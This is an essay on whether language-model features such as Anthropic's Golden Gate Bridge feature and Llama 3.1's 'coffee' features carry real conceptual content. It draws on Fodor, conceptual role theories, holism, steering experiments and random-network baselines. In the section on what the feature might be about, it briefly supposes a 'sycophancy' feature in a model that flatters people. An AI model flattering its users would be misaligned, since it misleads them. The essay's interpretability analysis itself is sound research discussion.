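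Piantadosi and Hill respond to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus listens in on a conversation between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly, though it has never seen what they are talking about. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text can't acquire meanings. Piantadosi and Hill agree that the octopus lacks something, but they compare it to people who didn't know that water is H₂O. Those people's word for water still had meaning, even though they could not have picked out water by its chemistry.

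Piantadosi and Hill also point out that many meaningful expressions, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Their main example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass or be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. You know what a stamp is without having considered all these cases, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. They suggest that something is a stamp, roughly, if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

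This is a good argument against the idea that having a concept requires a list of the things it applies to. It is a weaker argument against Fodor, whose causal account requires no such list. But a causal theory still has to explain why the concept applies to pheromone stamps, which have never caused anyone to have a thought, and a role in buying and sending seems to explain this rather well.

Piantadosi and Hill also cite evidence that the relations inside language models resemble human ones. In one study, a model trained on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour. In another, researchers aligned word representations from two languages well enough to translate between them, with no prior knowledge of which words corresponded. This success shows that real similarity structures can be irregular enough to be matched by shape. The structures match because speakers of different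 languages write about much the same world. Piantadosi and Hill similarly compare a model that learns concepts from text to a scientist who works out gravity from the movements of the moon. The method works because human concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the moon's movements.

Piantadosi and Hill write that the appropriate relations between concepts allow one to determine reference. The example of the villages suggests that relations among internal states are not enough for this. They also cite a study in which language models could align their structure with the real one after a few examples that connected words to things, and they take this to suggest that the models already had the right relations. On the regular circle of hues, where distances alone can't settle which state stands for which hue, naming one hue reduces the twelve possible assignments to two, and naming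 a neighbour leaves one. Such examples add a connection to the world, so a supporter of a causal theory can accept the result too.

### Whether two minds ever share a role

Conceptual role theories have another problem, which Piantadosi and Hill seem happy to accept. They write that if the meaning of "payment" changes even slightly, the meaning of "postage stamp" changes with it, as happened when credit cards came along. Views like this lead towards *semantic holism*, on which the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. Since no two people have all the same beliefs, it is hard to see how they could ever have the same thought.

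In Fodor and Lepore's example, you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska therefore has a relation that mine lacks. We could treat this relation as only a belief about Nebraska, and say that other relations make it the concept of Nebraska, if there were a principled distinction between a concept's meaning and beliefs that involve it. Fodor accepted the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that there is no such distinction.

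*Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) gives two reasons why Fodor rejected holism. He thought it led to relativism, which he hated, and that it threatened the laws of psychology. Such a law might predict that, other things being equal, people who want a beer and believe there is one in the fridge will go to the fridge. It can cover more than one person only if different people have the same belief. Interpretability has a similar problem, because a researcher who labels features in two models "deception" assumes that the features can have the same content even though the models' other states differ.

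The usual answer is that contents need only be similar. Fodor and Lepore object that things are always similar in some respect, and that which respect can matter a great deal. Imitation diamonds resemble diamonds, but they won't satisfy somebody who wants a diamond. A landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, because the tiger's stripes camouflage it. Fodor and Lepore doubt that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires would still work if the contents they rely on were merely similar.

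Laakso and Cottrell's measure gives a more definite answer than Fodor and Lepore expected, at least for states that two networks produce on the same inputs. In Fodor and Lepore's example, your concept of a rock is like mine except that you also think rocks are more animate than turtles. They use it to show that two concepts can agree on all the axes we share and still differ. A measure that uses all the distances would register this difference, because the distance between rocks and turtles would not be the same for you as for me. But it doesn't determine how big a difference is too big, or which differences matter.

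Townsend trained networks with 5 to 25 units in the middle layer to recognise people in two sets of photographs. When he compared the distances between all photographs, pairs of networks had average correlations of 0.83 and 0.74. When he compared only the average states for each person, the correlation was 0.07 in both sets. A likely reason is that any network that does this task well places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. This can produce a high overall correlation even if the networks differ completely in which people they place near each other. The problem doesn't always arise, since the correlations between the averages were above 0.8 for networks with 80 units.

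Neuroscientists use a related method. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) recommends it because researchers don't have to decide which unit of a model corresponds to which channel of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that the method can mislead researchers about mechanism when they compare primate vision with deep networks.

### Features and holism

In 1999 Fodor and Lepore wrote that nobody knew of a brain state common to, say, the thought that something is red and the thought that red is as far from green as blue is from yellow. They added that connectionist networks notoriously lacked such common parts. Sparse autoencoder features look like candidates for these parts, since the same feature recurs across contexts and researchers can steer features one at a time. If a word in a language model gets its meaning from a combination of such features, perhaps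 it doesn't get that meaning from its relations to all the other words.

In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) considers this challenge to a holistic view he had defended with two colleagues. On the holistic view, a language model represents the meaning of "king" by placing it near "queen" and "prince". On the alternative, which he calls the feature composition view, "king" is a sum of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. An autoencoder does rebuild each activation by adding up features, but Grindrod argues by analogy that this does not establish the feature composition view. If you print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you can rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns are not parts of the words' meanings.

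He then looks at what the features are. His worked example is the token "growing" in the opening of *Moby Dick*, where Ishmael finds himself growing grim about the mouth. In a small model with an autoencoder of 4,096 features, only four features were noticeably active on this token:

- a feature for "grow" and its other forms, at 45 percent of its maximum;
- a feature for words that predict "me", "myself" or "I", at 15 percent;
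- a feature for words ending in "-ing", at 12 percent;
- a feature for verbs to do with the body, at 8 percent.

Grindrod chose this case because it is unusually clean, and the four features describe the word's role in the sentence. But they don't break the meaning of "growing" into simpler parts, since the first feature already means more or less "grow". Features randomly sampled from a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, don't look much like basic meanings either. One is for references to air conditioning systems, and another is for the keyword "namespace" in computer code.

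The penalty in an autoencoder's training favours this kind of specificity, because one active feature for blue squares can incur a smaller penalty than separate features for *blue* and *square*. An autoencoder may also learn a feature for women's names other than "Lily" because a separate feature already covers "Lily". The biggest dictionaries have far more features than a language has words, so their size does not force them to find the few elements from which other meanings are built.

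Grindrod concludes that features are further items on the same level as words, with their own places in the network of similarities, rather than parts of word meanings. On this view, holism survives. This seems right as far as it goes, because an item can be picked out separately even if its meaning depends on the others. A banknote, for example, is a separate piece of paper, but its value depends on what people will sell for it.

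Grindrod adds the condition that features must be countable. There is always another direction between any two, so if every direction counted as a feature, the features would not form a network of distinct items. He replies that there is presumably no meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning systems*. But he needs meaningful directions to be separate from each other, which is a stronger condition than countability. Fractions are countable, for example, yet there is always another fraction between any two. His support for this stronger condition is mostly an intuition about meaning. An autoencoder's dictionary of features is always finite, but that is a fact about the autoencoder, and repeated training can produce different dictionaries.

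The condition also leaves out a way to identify the same item in both models, which words have and features lack. Grindrod and his colleagues hold that two models represent a word's meaning alike to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Anyone can check this for "king", because its spelling identifies it in each model, but a feature has no spelling. Researchers could match features across models by their labels, but then the match depends on an interpreter. Matching them by the texts that activate them relies on causes outside the network. Researchers could also match all the features at once by the shape they form together, as others did with the words of two languages, but the villages would fit both models equally well.

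## The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A feature's position among other features doesn't settle what it is about, so researchers also look at which inputs activate it and what the model writes when they change it. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in the same study as the code-error feature. They published the study in May 2024 and posted it to arXiv in 2026.

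### Finding one direction among millions

The team trained three autoencoders on activations from the model's middle layer, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 directions. Many directions were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). About 2 percent were dead in the smallest autoencoder, 35 percent in the middle one and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live features. The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder.

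Nobody could read through 12 million features. The team's main search method was to give the model a short prompt and list the features most active on one word of it. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five strongest were:

- the Golden Gate Bridge feature;
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages;
- a feature for phrases that contain "Golden Gate";
- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as the Königin-Luise-Brücke;
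- a feature for names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

The researchers also searched with a photograph of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any image, so they first removed those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature again came first, followed by two features for places and phone numbers in San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails. None of the features for the word "bridge" was on this second list. This is some of the study's best evidence that the top feature responds to more than a name.

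Whether a concept gets its own feature depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest of the three dictionaries, a feature for tourist attractions responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. A single San Francisco feature in that dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The lack of a feature doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

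### How well the label fits

The label came from the texts that activated the feature most strongly. To test how well it fit in general, the team had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, score roughly 1,000 cases in which the feature was active. The scale ran from 0, meaning the label was irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, meaning it cleanly described the text that activated the feature.

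Nearly all the strong activations fitted the label. Some weaker ones were responses to similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations, which have different consequences for content. If activation strength expresses confidence, a weak activation might mean something like "possibly the Golden Gate Bridge". But the autoencoder may have failed to separate two features, or the label may be slightly wrong, in which case the feature was never exactly about the bridge.

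*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on a discussion forum, objects that the label describes only the feature's strongest activations. By the team's scores, the bridge is irrelevant to the text in the median case where the feature is active. The critic estimates by eye from the team's graph that the label fits less than 10 percent of activations, and compares using it to calling water "the drowning liquid". A reader replied that strong activations affect the model's output more, so one should weight each activation by its strength.

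Counting activations and weighting them by strength can give very different results. Suppose a feature is active 100 times, 92 times at strength 1 on unrelated text and 8 times at strength 20 on text about the bridge. The bridge label fits only 8 percent of the activations, but those make up 63 percent of the total strength (160 of 252). The weighted figure is more useful for explaining what the model writes, while the simple count matters more for an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active at any strength.

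These scores measure *specificity*, how reliably the bridge is present when the feature is active. The team found it harder to measure *sensitivity*, how reliably the feature is active when the bridge is present. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. In every case, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. The critic suggests the simpler test of searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature stays inactive.

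The bridge feature was one of four the team chose because they had straightforward interpretations, so these results don't show how well labels fit in general. Other researchers have since found coherent labels that fail on retesting. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the bridge feature somewhat fragile because other bridges can activate it.

### What steering did

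To steer the model, the team fixed the feature's strength at a chosen value *c* and let the later layers continue from the changed activation. They kept the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If **d** is the feature's direction (scaled to length 1) and *f* is its ordinary strength, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f)\,\mathbf{d}$$

Where the feature is inactive, *f* is 0 and the intervention just adds *c* times the direction. The team intervened at every token and, for the bridge feature, set *c* to ten times the highest strength they had observed.

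When asked about its physical form, the unsteered model answered that it was an AI and had none. The steered model answered, "my physical form is the iconic bridge itself", as Anthropic reported when it announced the study. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that the company then put a steered version online for 24 hours. If asked how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and if asked for a love story, it would tell one about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, and it suggested "Golden Gate" because of the pelican's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

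The steered model's answer may not show that it mistook itself for a bridge. The intervention also changed the activations on the words of the question, and a strong push towards bridge-related text, combined with a question about what one looks like, might produce the same answer without any state that was about the model itself. The strength of the steering is another reason for caution, as it was with the code-error feature. Interesting effects typically required values outside the observed range, which the team suspects is because it changed one feature at a time, whereas related features are usually active together. At around a hundred times the observed maximum, steering typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

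### What the feature might be about

The label names one of several possible contents. The feature might be about the bridge, its English name, text about it, or San Francisco landmarks in general. It might also make the model write about the bridge without being about anything. Chalmers raises this possibility for a feature labelled "sycophancy", since a model can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The table lists inputs that would help distinguish the candidates, with "yes" where the feature should be active if that candidate is correct.

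| Input | The bridge | Its English name | Text about it | San Francisco landmarks | Whatever makes the model write about it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese sentence about the bridge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tested: strongly active |
| A photograph of the bridge | Yes | No | No | Yes | Perhaps | Tested: active |
| Text about another San Francisco landmark | No | No | No | Yes | No | Tested: weakly active |
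| A description that never names the bridge | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate test |
| A recipe for a cocktail called "Golden Gate Bridge" | No | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested |
| A passage about the bridge that ends by asking for a soup recipe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tested |

The feature activates on the Japanese sentence, which counts against the English name as its content. It also activates on the photograph, which counts against text alone and against the name in any language. Other landmarks activate it only weakly, which counts against landmarks in general, although a supporter of that candidate could say that the bridge is the most typical landmark. The steered model's answers are evidence against that reply because they were about this bridge and not about Alcatraz.

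The team's three tests don't rule out the bridge itself or the state that merely makes the model write about it. They also don't rule out "text or pictures about the bridge", a candidate that isn't in the table.

### Why a picture is not a correct case

This extra candidate is an instance of what Fodor called the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state means whatever reliably causes it. If both bridges and pictures of bridges cause the state, it means "bridge or picture of a bridge". A picture then counts as a correct case, and so does anything else that activates the state. The face area's response to an electrical outlet raised the same problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that the problem arises in machine learning whenever researchers infer what a state represents from what it correlates with.

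Robert Cummins points out a second problem with the theory in *Covariance II*. Some things that cause the symbol for a cat are not cats, and some cats fail to cause it. These gaps correspond to imperfect specificity and imperfect sensitivity. With better measurements, we would know how big the gaps are, but not which of the feature's causes are mistakes.

Nobody is mistaken when a photograph makes them think of the Golden Gate Bridge, and a feature that responds to the photograph may not be in error either. A theory still has to explain why the photograph isn't part of what the feature is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, in which someone hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" and thinks of a dog. The question caused the thought and the person has no false belief, yet the thought is about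 dogs and not about questions.

The problem is worse for a language model because it receives only words and pictures. If the feature meant "the Golden Gate Bridge is here", almost every activation would be false. If it means "this input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge", it activates correctly on both the photograph and the Japanese sentence, and activating on text about Alcatraz is a small mistake. This second reading seems much more natural for a system that predicts text, but it makes the feature about the input as well as the bridge, and the label mentions only the bridge.

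The causal chain also has many links. Landau and Keren note that reflected light and a retinal image come between a dog and the brain state it causes, and that correlation doesn't show whether the state is about the dog, the light or the image. For the model, the chain runs from the bridge through a photographer or writer to a file, then to tokens or image data, and then through the early layers. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether language models' states are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks the models can represent at least the structure of the world outside language.

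### Fodor's counterfactual test

Fodor proposed a solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and refined it in 1990, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. The idea is that mistaken causes depend on correct ones. A cow on a dark night can make you think "horse", but only because horses make you think "horse". If horses stopped doing so, cows on dark nights would stop too. If you got better at recognising cows in the dark, horses would still make you think "horse". Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. In its simplest form, a state F means B, even though some other thing P also causes it, if:

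1. it is a law that Bs cause F;
2. if Bs did not cause F, Ps would not cause it either;
3. if Ps did not cause F, Bs still would.

This allows for what Fodor called *robustness*. Lancaster University's *Fodor* course notes explain that a symbol can still mean "cow" when something other than a cow causes it.

If the Golden Gate Bridge had never existed, nobody would have photographed it or written about it, and the model would presumably never have learned the bridge feature. A convincing fake photograph would not have activated it. If the model had been unable to process images, the bridge could still have affected the feature through text. The photograph's effect on the feature therefore depends on the bridge's effect, but not the other way round, so the test favours the bridge.

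However, this version of the test changes the network's history, and the result is different if we keep the finished network and change only its present connections. Demolishing the bridge tomorrow would not change how existing photographs and sentences activate the feature, so their effect does not depend on the bridge's. But the bridge can reach the network only through words or pictures, so its effect does depend on theirs. It does not depend on any one language or medium, since blocking English would leave Japanese, and blocking all text would leave photographs.

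Researchers could test part of this second version by editing the network so that words about the bridge no longer activate the feature, then checking whether photographs still do. In another copy, they could block the photographs and check the words. If blocking the words also stopped the photographs from activating the feature, but blocking the photographs left the words working, Fodor's test would favour words over pictures. If each still worked without the other, it would favour neither. Templeton and colleagues did not try this, and neither result would tell us whether the words were activating the feature as words or as information about a bridge.

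The most common objection to Fodor's proposal is that it begs the question. The obvious reason pictures of the bridge depend on the bridge for their effect is that we use the state to think about the bridge, but that is what the theory is meant to explain. In *Robustness without asymmetry*, Manfredi and Summerfield (1992) argue that Fodor fails to give sufficient conditions for content that don't presuppose it.

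Another objection is that some causes bypass recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a state that both dogs and blows to the head can cause, where the blow would cause it whether or not dogs did. Steering is similar, since fixing the feature at ten times its maximum activates it whether or not anything about the bridge would. So on the simple version of the test, the feature doesn't mean just the bridge. A supporter of the test can exclude tampering, but has to define it without mentioning what the feature is about.

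The proposal may also leave the content too vague, even if the dependence runs in the right direction. A commenter in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* points out that whatever causal relation links a thought to cows also links it to stages in the lives of cows and to undetached parts of cows. Likewise, whatever links the feature to the bridge also links it to the bridge's towers and to the bridge as it was last Tuesday. *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* argues that Fodor also needs an assumption about which properties of a thing do the causing. The feature might respond to the property of being the Golden Gate Bridge, or only to a certain combination of orange paint, suspension cables and fog. Shea offers an alternative to asymmetric dependence, in which a state's function fixes its content.

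### Inputs and outputs

The study supports the causal claims that text and pictures about the bridge activate the feature and that raising the feature makes the model write about the bridge. Chalmers connects the first kind of claim with theories that base content on the information a state carries, and the second with theories that base it on how a system uses the state. He thinks information-based theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use-based theories often leave content indeterminate. Many philosophers now appeal to both information and use.

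The claim that a feature responds to the bridge and the claim that it affects what the model writes are independent. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function. Increasing activation along a direction could also make a model write "Golden Gate Bridge" even if no ordinary text about the bridge activates that direction.

In practice, a feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. The team gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They turned off each active feature in turn and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the right answer, Sacramento, over Albany. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. A feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was in the top five by effect but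 was only the 70th most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

When the two claims agree, they are better evidence together than either is alone. The team chose the label by looking at texts that activated the feature, and then raised the feature's activation in conversations where it had been inactive. The result matched the label, though it could easily have been different. In seven cases where steering with a feature worked, the team also tried steering with a direction computed from the few examples used to find the feature. This worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five, so a direction that fits some examples evidently doesn't always have the matching effect.

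Agreement also helps rule out coincidence. Among 12 million features, some could match a label by chance, at least on a small set of examples. Landau and Keren describe a similar problem in comparisons between models. Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger models produce more accidental correlations, and that many reported similarities between models disappeared after they corrected for this. A feature is much less likely to match "Golden Gate Bridge" by chance and also make the model recommend paying the toll.

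Anthropic draws the stronger conclusion that the features are likely to be "a faithful part of how the model internally represents ...", because changing them changes the model's behaviour in corresponding ways. The experiments support the claim that the bridge feature is part of how the model produces its answers, but several contents fit both the inputs that activate the feature and the outputs it affects. For example, it could represent the bridge itself or the way people write about it, since the toll, fog and suspension cables are facts about the bridge that people often mention when they write about it.

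A feature's effect on outputs can also be narrower than the range of inputs it responds to. The team found another feature that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and in their example, raising it to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge. Someone who saw only that answer might have labelled it a bridge feature. This weakens the case against the landmark candidate, since a feature for San Francisco landmarks might also push the model towards the most famous one.

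The soup request in the table would test whether the bridge feature is only a push to write about the bridge. If the feature stayed strongly active while the model wrote an ordinary soup recipe, its activity in normal use would have to be more than such a push. But the test would not show whether the feature represents the bridge itself or "text or pictures about the bridge", because the model encounters the bridge only through text and pictures.

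## Coherent labels that fail: the coffee feature and untrained networks

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested whether results like those for the bridge feature hold more widely by trying the same methods on Llama 3.1, a publicly available model with 8 billion parameters. It used a public set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. A second language model wrote the labels.

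Their first results were much like those for the bridge. A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese. A coefficient set the strength of steering, with 0 changing nothing. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita. With a coefficient of 2 on the coffee feature, it continued with coffee, usually black. The unsteered model also named coffee as the Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast, but with a coefficient of −2 it wrote about a health product instead.

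### Coffee and coffins

Another feature, in layer 29, has the label "references to coffee". It was active on coffins but not on the coffee terms in the café passage, because Llama treats "coffee" as a single token and the feature responds to "coff", a different token that Llama uses to start words like "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model wrote "coffin". When they steered the feature with a coefficient of −20, the model replaced "coffin" with "casket" but still described the burial.

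Taken alone, steering the feature upwards seems to confirm the label. With coefficients of 10, 20 and 30, the model named coffee as its favourite drink and praised it at length. But the answer has to be a drink, and coffee is the obvious drink that starts with "coff". Steering upwards on the funeral sentence would be more informative. If the feature is about coffee, the model's continuation should get strange, and if it is about "coff", the model should just write "coffin".

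Ronge and colleagues varied the prompt for a feature labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts". When the prompt asked for a country in North Africa, steering changed the answer from Algeria to Morocco. When the prompt was "My day starts", stronger steering produced several mentions of the morning and none of Morocco. The feature also responds to "morsel" and "morals", so it seems to be about the letters "mor".

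This qualifies the earlier point that inputs and outputs are better evidence together than apart. Even together, they are good evidence for a label only if rival labels would have predicted something else. The evidence for the bridge label is stronger because the feature affected answers about spending money and falling in love, where the prompt did not mention the bridge.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the "coff" and "mor" features represent strings of characters, which undermines the claim that autoencoders extract something like human concepts. It does undermine these two labels, but a string of characters is a reasonable thing for a language model to represent, especially three layers before the output, where the model has to settle on its next token. "Words that start with coff" is a better label than "coffee", though it doesn't explain why the feature stayed inactive on "coffee"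 itself. The feature may have content that no short label captures.

### How often steering worked

Ronge and colleagues report examples, not a success rate. They argue that if people are to rely on these methods for safety, even a few failures that are easy to find are a cause for concern. Their results vary a lot:

| Label (shortened) | Prompt | Unsteered | Steered (coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|
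| Regret, mourning and sadness | "The best thing that ever happened to me was" | the day I met you | the day I lost my sight (10) |
| Lists and list-making | "Photosynthesis is characterized by" | a normal explanation | a lettered list of pigments (15) |
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee (5), hot tea and then coffee (6 and 8) |
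| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American Robin (2, 5 and 10) |

Some of these failures may be due to chance. Each result is a single 70-token continuation, and the model picks tokens partly at random. Weak steering can change which sport the model mentions even if the feature has nothing to do with soccer. The unsteered continuation of "My favorite drink is" also differs between two of the study's tables. Testing whether the tennis feature favours soccer at low strength would require running the prompt many times with and without steering. The robin is less likely to be due to chance, because it appeared at all three strengths.

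The labels were also a poor guide to differences between features. Three features in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee". With a coefficient of 5, the feature in layer 6 made the model repeat the word "coffee" with almost no grammar, and the one in layer 19 produced a fluent paragraph about coffee. With the one in layer 29, the output still mentioned the margarita.

Ronge and colleagues recommend spending less effort on what features represent and more on predicting and controlling the model's output. They compare this to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on evidence from patients without a full account of how the drugs work. This may be good advice for safety, but it doesn't settle whether features have conceptual content without an interpreter.

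### Why the strongest examples mislead

A labelling model usually labels a feature from a few texts that activate it strongly. Suppose that 95 percent of the words that activate the "coff" feature relate to coffee and 5 percent to coffins. A random sample of twenty of these words will include no coffin words about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). If coffin words activate the feature slightly less than coffee words do, the twenty strongest examples may not include any. The model would then output the label "references to coffee", which accurately describes every text it was given.

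In an extreme case, a layer 15 feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" is active on almost 97 percent of all tokens. Its strongest activations may be about the climate, but the label doesn't explain the others. Another feature, whose label mentions "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responds after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not to the word "coffee" on its own.

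One remedy is to allow a feature several labels. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collect 1,000 texts from the top 1 percent of a feature's activations and sort them into five groups by similarity. A language model then labels each group from its twenty strongest examples. If the five labels are alike, the feature probably responds to one kind of thing; otherwise it has several unrelated triggers. OpenAI had listed one neuron in the model GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept, but its texts included one group about numbers and time periods and another about indefinite articles.

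To check the labels, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts to fit each one and compared them with 1,000 random texts. Their score is the proportion of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more than the random text, so a useless label should score about 0.5. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older method with one label per neuron scored 0.64. The best of PRISM's five labels for each neuron averaged 0.85, but all five averaged only 0.65. Part of the improvement comes from choosing the best of five, which would raise the score somewhat even if the labels differed only by luck.

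The five labels for an autoencoder feature in the model Gemma 2 were more alike than those for any other type of unit in the study, which makes them the most coherent by this measure. Yet the best label scored only 0.54 on average, and a rival method scored 0.58, neither of which is clearly better than chance. The low scores may be partly due to the paper's formula, which counts a tie as a failure, because an autoencoder feature is often at exactly zero on both texts. Even so, five labels that agree with each other can all be bad at predicting when the feature will be active.

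### Texts that should have activated the feature

In the coffin problem a feature responds to too much, but a feature can also respond to too little, and looking at the texts that activate it can't reveal this. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) give a language model fifteen texts that activate a feature and ask for ten more of the same kind. They measure sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. They don't use labels, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

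Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from an autoencoder with about a million directions, trained on Gemma 2, and could test 2,061 of them. Most did well. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 (6 percent) responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 responded to at most a fifth. They call this "many" interpretable features, which seems a bit strong. But they had to leave out features that were rare or needed a longer stretch of text, and we don't know how those would have done.

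To test whether the new texts were just bad imitations, a study had people rate 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature they were meant to activate, mixed with controls. The raters judged 79 percent of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature. So when such a text fails to activate the feature, people generally can't see what it lacks.

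Such a miss could mean that the feature is about, say, watermelons and failed to respond to one. It could also mean that the feature was always about something narrower, which the original fifteen texts shared and no human reader noticed. The same question came up when the face area responded to an electrical outlet, though there the possible error was responding too much. We can use sensitivity scores to measure how often the feature and the reader disagree, but not to determine which of them has the category right.

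### A dead salmon and a random network

So far the labels have been wrong about particular features. A more general worry is that the method might produce good labels for a network that has learned nothing.

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data in a way that was common at the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity was related to the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 1,000 spots that have nothing to do with emotion and accept any result that would occur by chance 5 percent of the time, you would expect about 50 false positives.

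*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT language model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activation patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They found some in various layers, and a probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. Such a correction doesn't remove the paper's harder cases, in which results are much better than chance but no better than those from a random network.

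Sparse autoencoders have this harder problem. Heap and colleagues (2025), whom the paper cites, found apparently interpretable features in transformers (the type of network behind current language models) with random weights.

A coffee feature could arise in an untrained network because the network already assigns each token a random direction, stored as a list of numbers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the direction for "coffee" overlaps little with those of other tokens. Transformers carry each token's numbers forward from layer to layer while adding to them. An autoencoder could therefore learn a feature for that direction, which would be active on the word "coffee" and little else. A labelling model would label the feature "coffee", and that label would predict its activity very well.

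The same may be true of topics. A transformer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones even if it hasn't been trained to do so usefully. Texts that mention espresso also tend to mention cups and baristas, so the activations they produce will have something in common. In both cases, the autoencoder finds a pattern that human writers had already put in the text. The network only preserved the pattern, and the labelling model named it.

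### Comparing with a baseline

This suggests comparing the trained network with random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes choosing a measure of success, such as how well the labels predict activity, and running the whole procedure on the trained network and on *B* random versions of it. If *k* of the random versions do at least as well, then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

If none of 20 random versions does as well as the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If six of them do, *p* is 7/21, and the labels are no evidence that training made a difference. When the paper applied the test to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects got much smaller.

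Randomizing every weight tests whether the result depends on training at all. Randomizing one block of layers tests whether it depends on that block, and using a half-trained network tests how late in training it appears. For the well-behaved coffee feature, the response to German and Japanese is more informative than the response to "coffee", because nothing in a random network would make the directions for the English word and its Japanese translation similar. Steering is also more informative, because a random network can't write sentences, so pushing it along its coffee direction, however strongly, won't make it recommend coffee.

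Causal methods can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers matched the parts of a random network to the steps of an algorithm, and the match held up under interventions. This can happen when researchers are free to choose a complicated enough mapping. Steering with a single direction leaves them much less freedom, so it is less likely to succeed by accident.

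Beating the baseline also doesn't show that a label is right. The "coff" feature might do so easily, and we would still have to choose between coffee and "coff". The paper calls an explanation *identifiable* if the evidence, given the kinds of explanation under consideration, can single it out. It describes two ways for this to fail:

- In *underspecification*, several explanations fit the same observations. Coffee and "coff" both fit what the model wrote about its favourite drink.
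- In *overdetermination*, a network has several mechanisms that would each be enough to produce the same behaviour. Turning one off may then change nothing, even if the network normally uses it.

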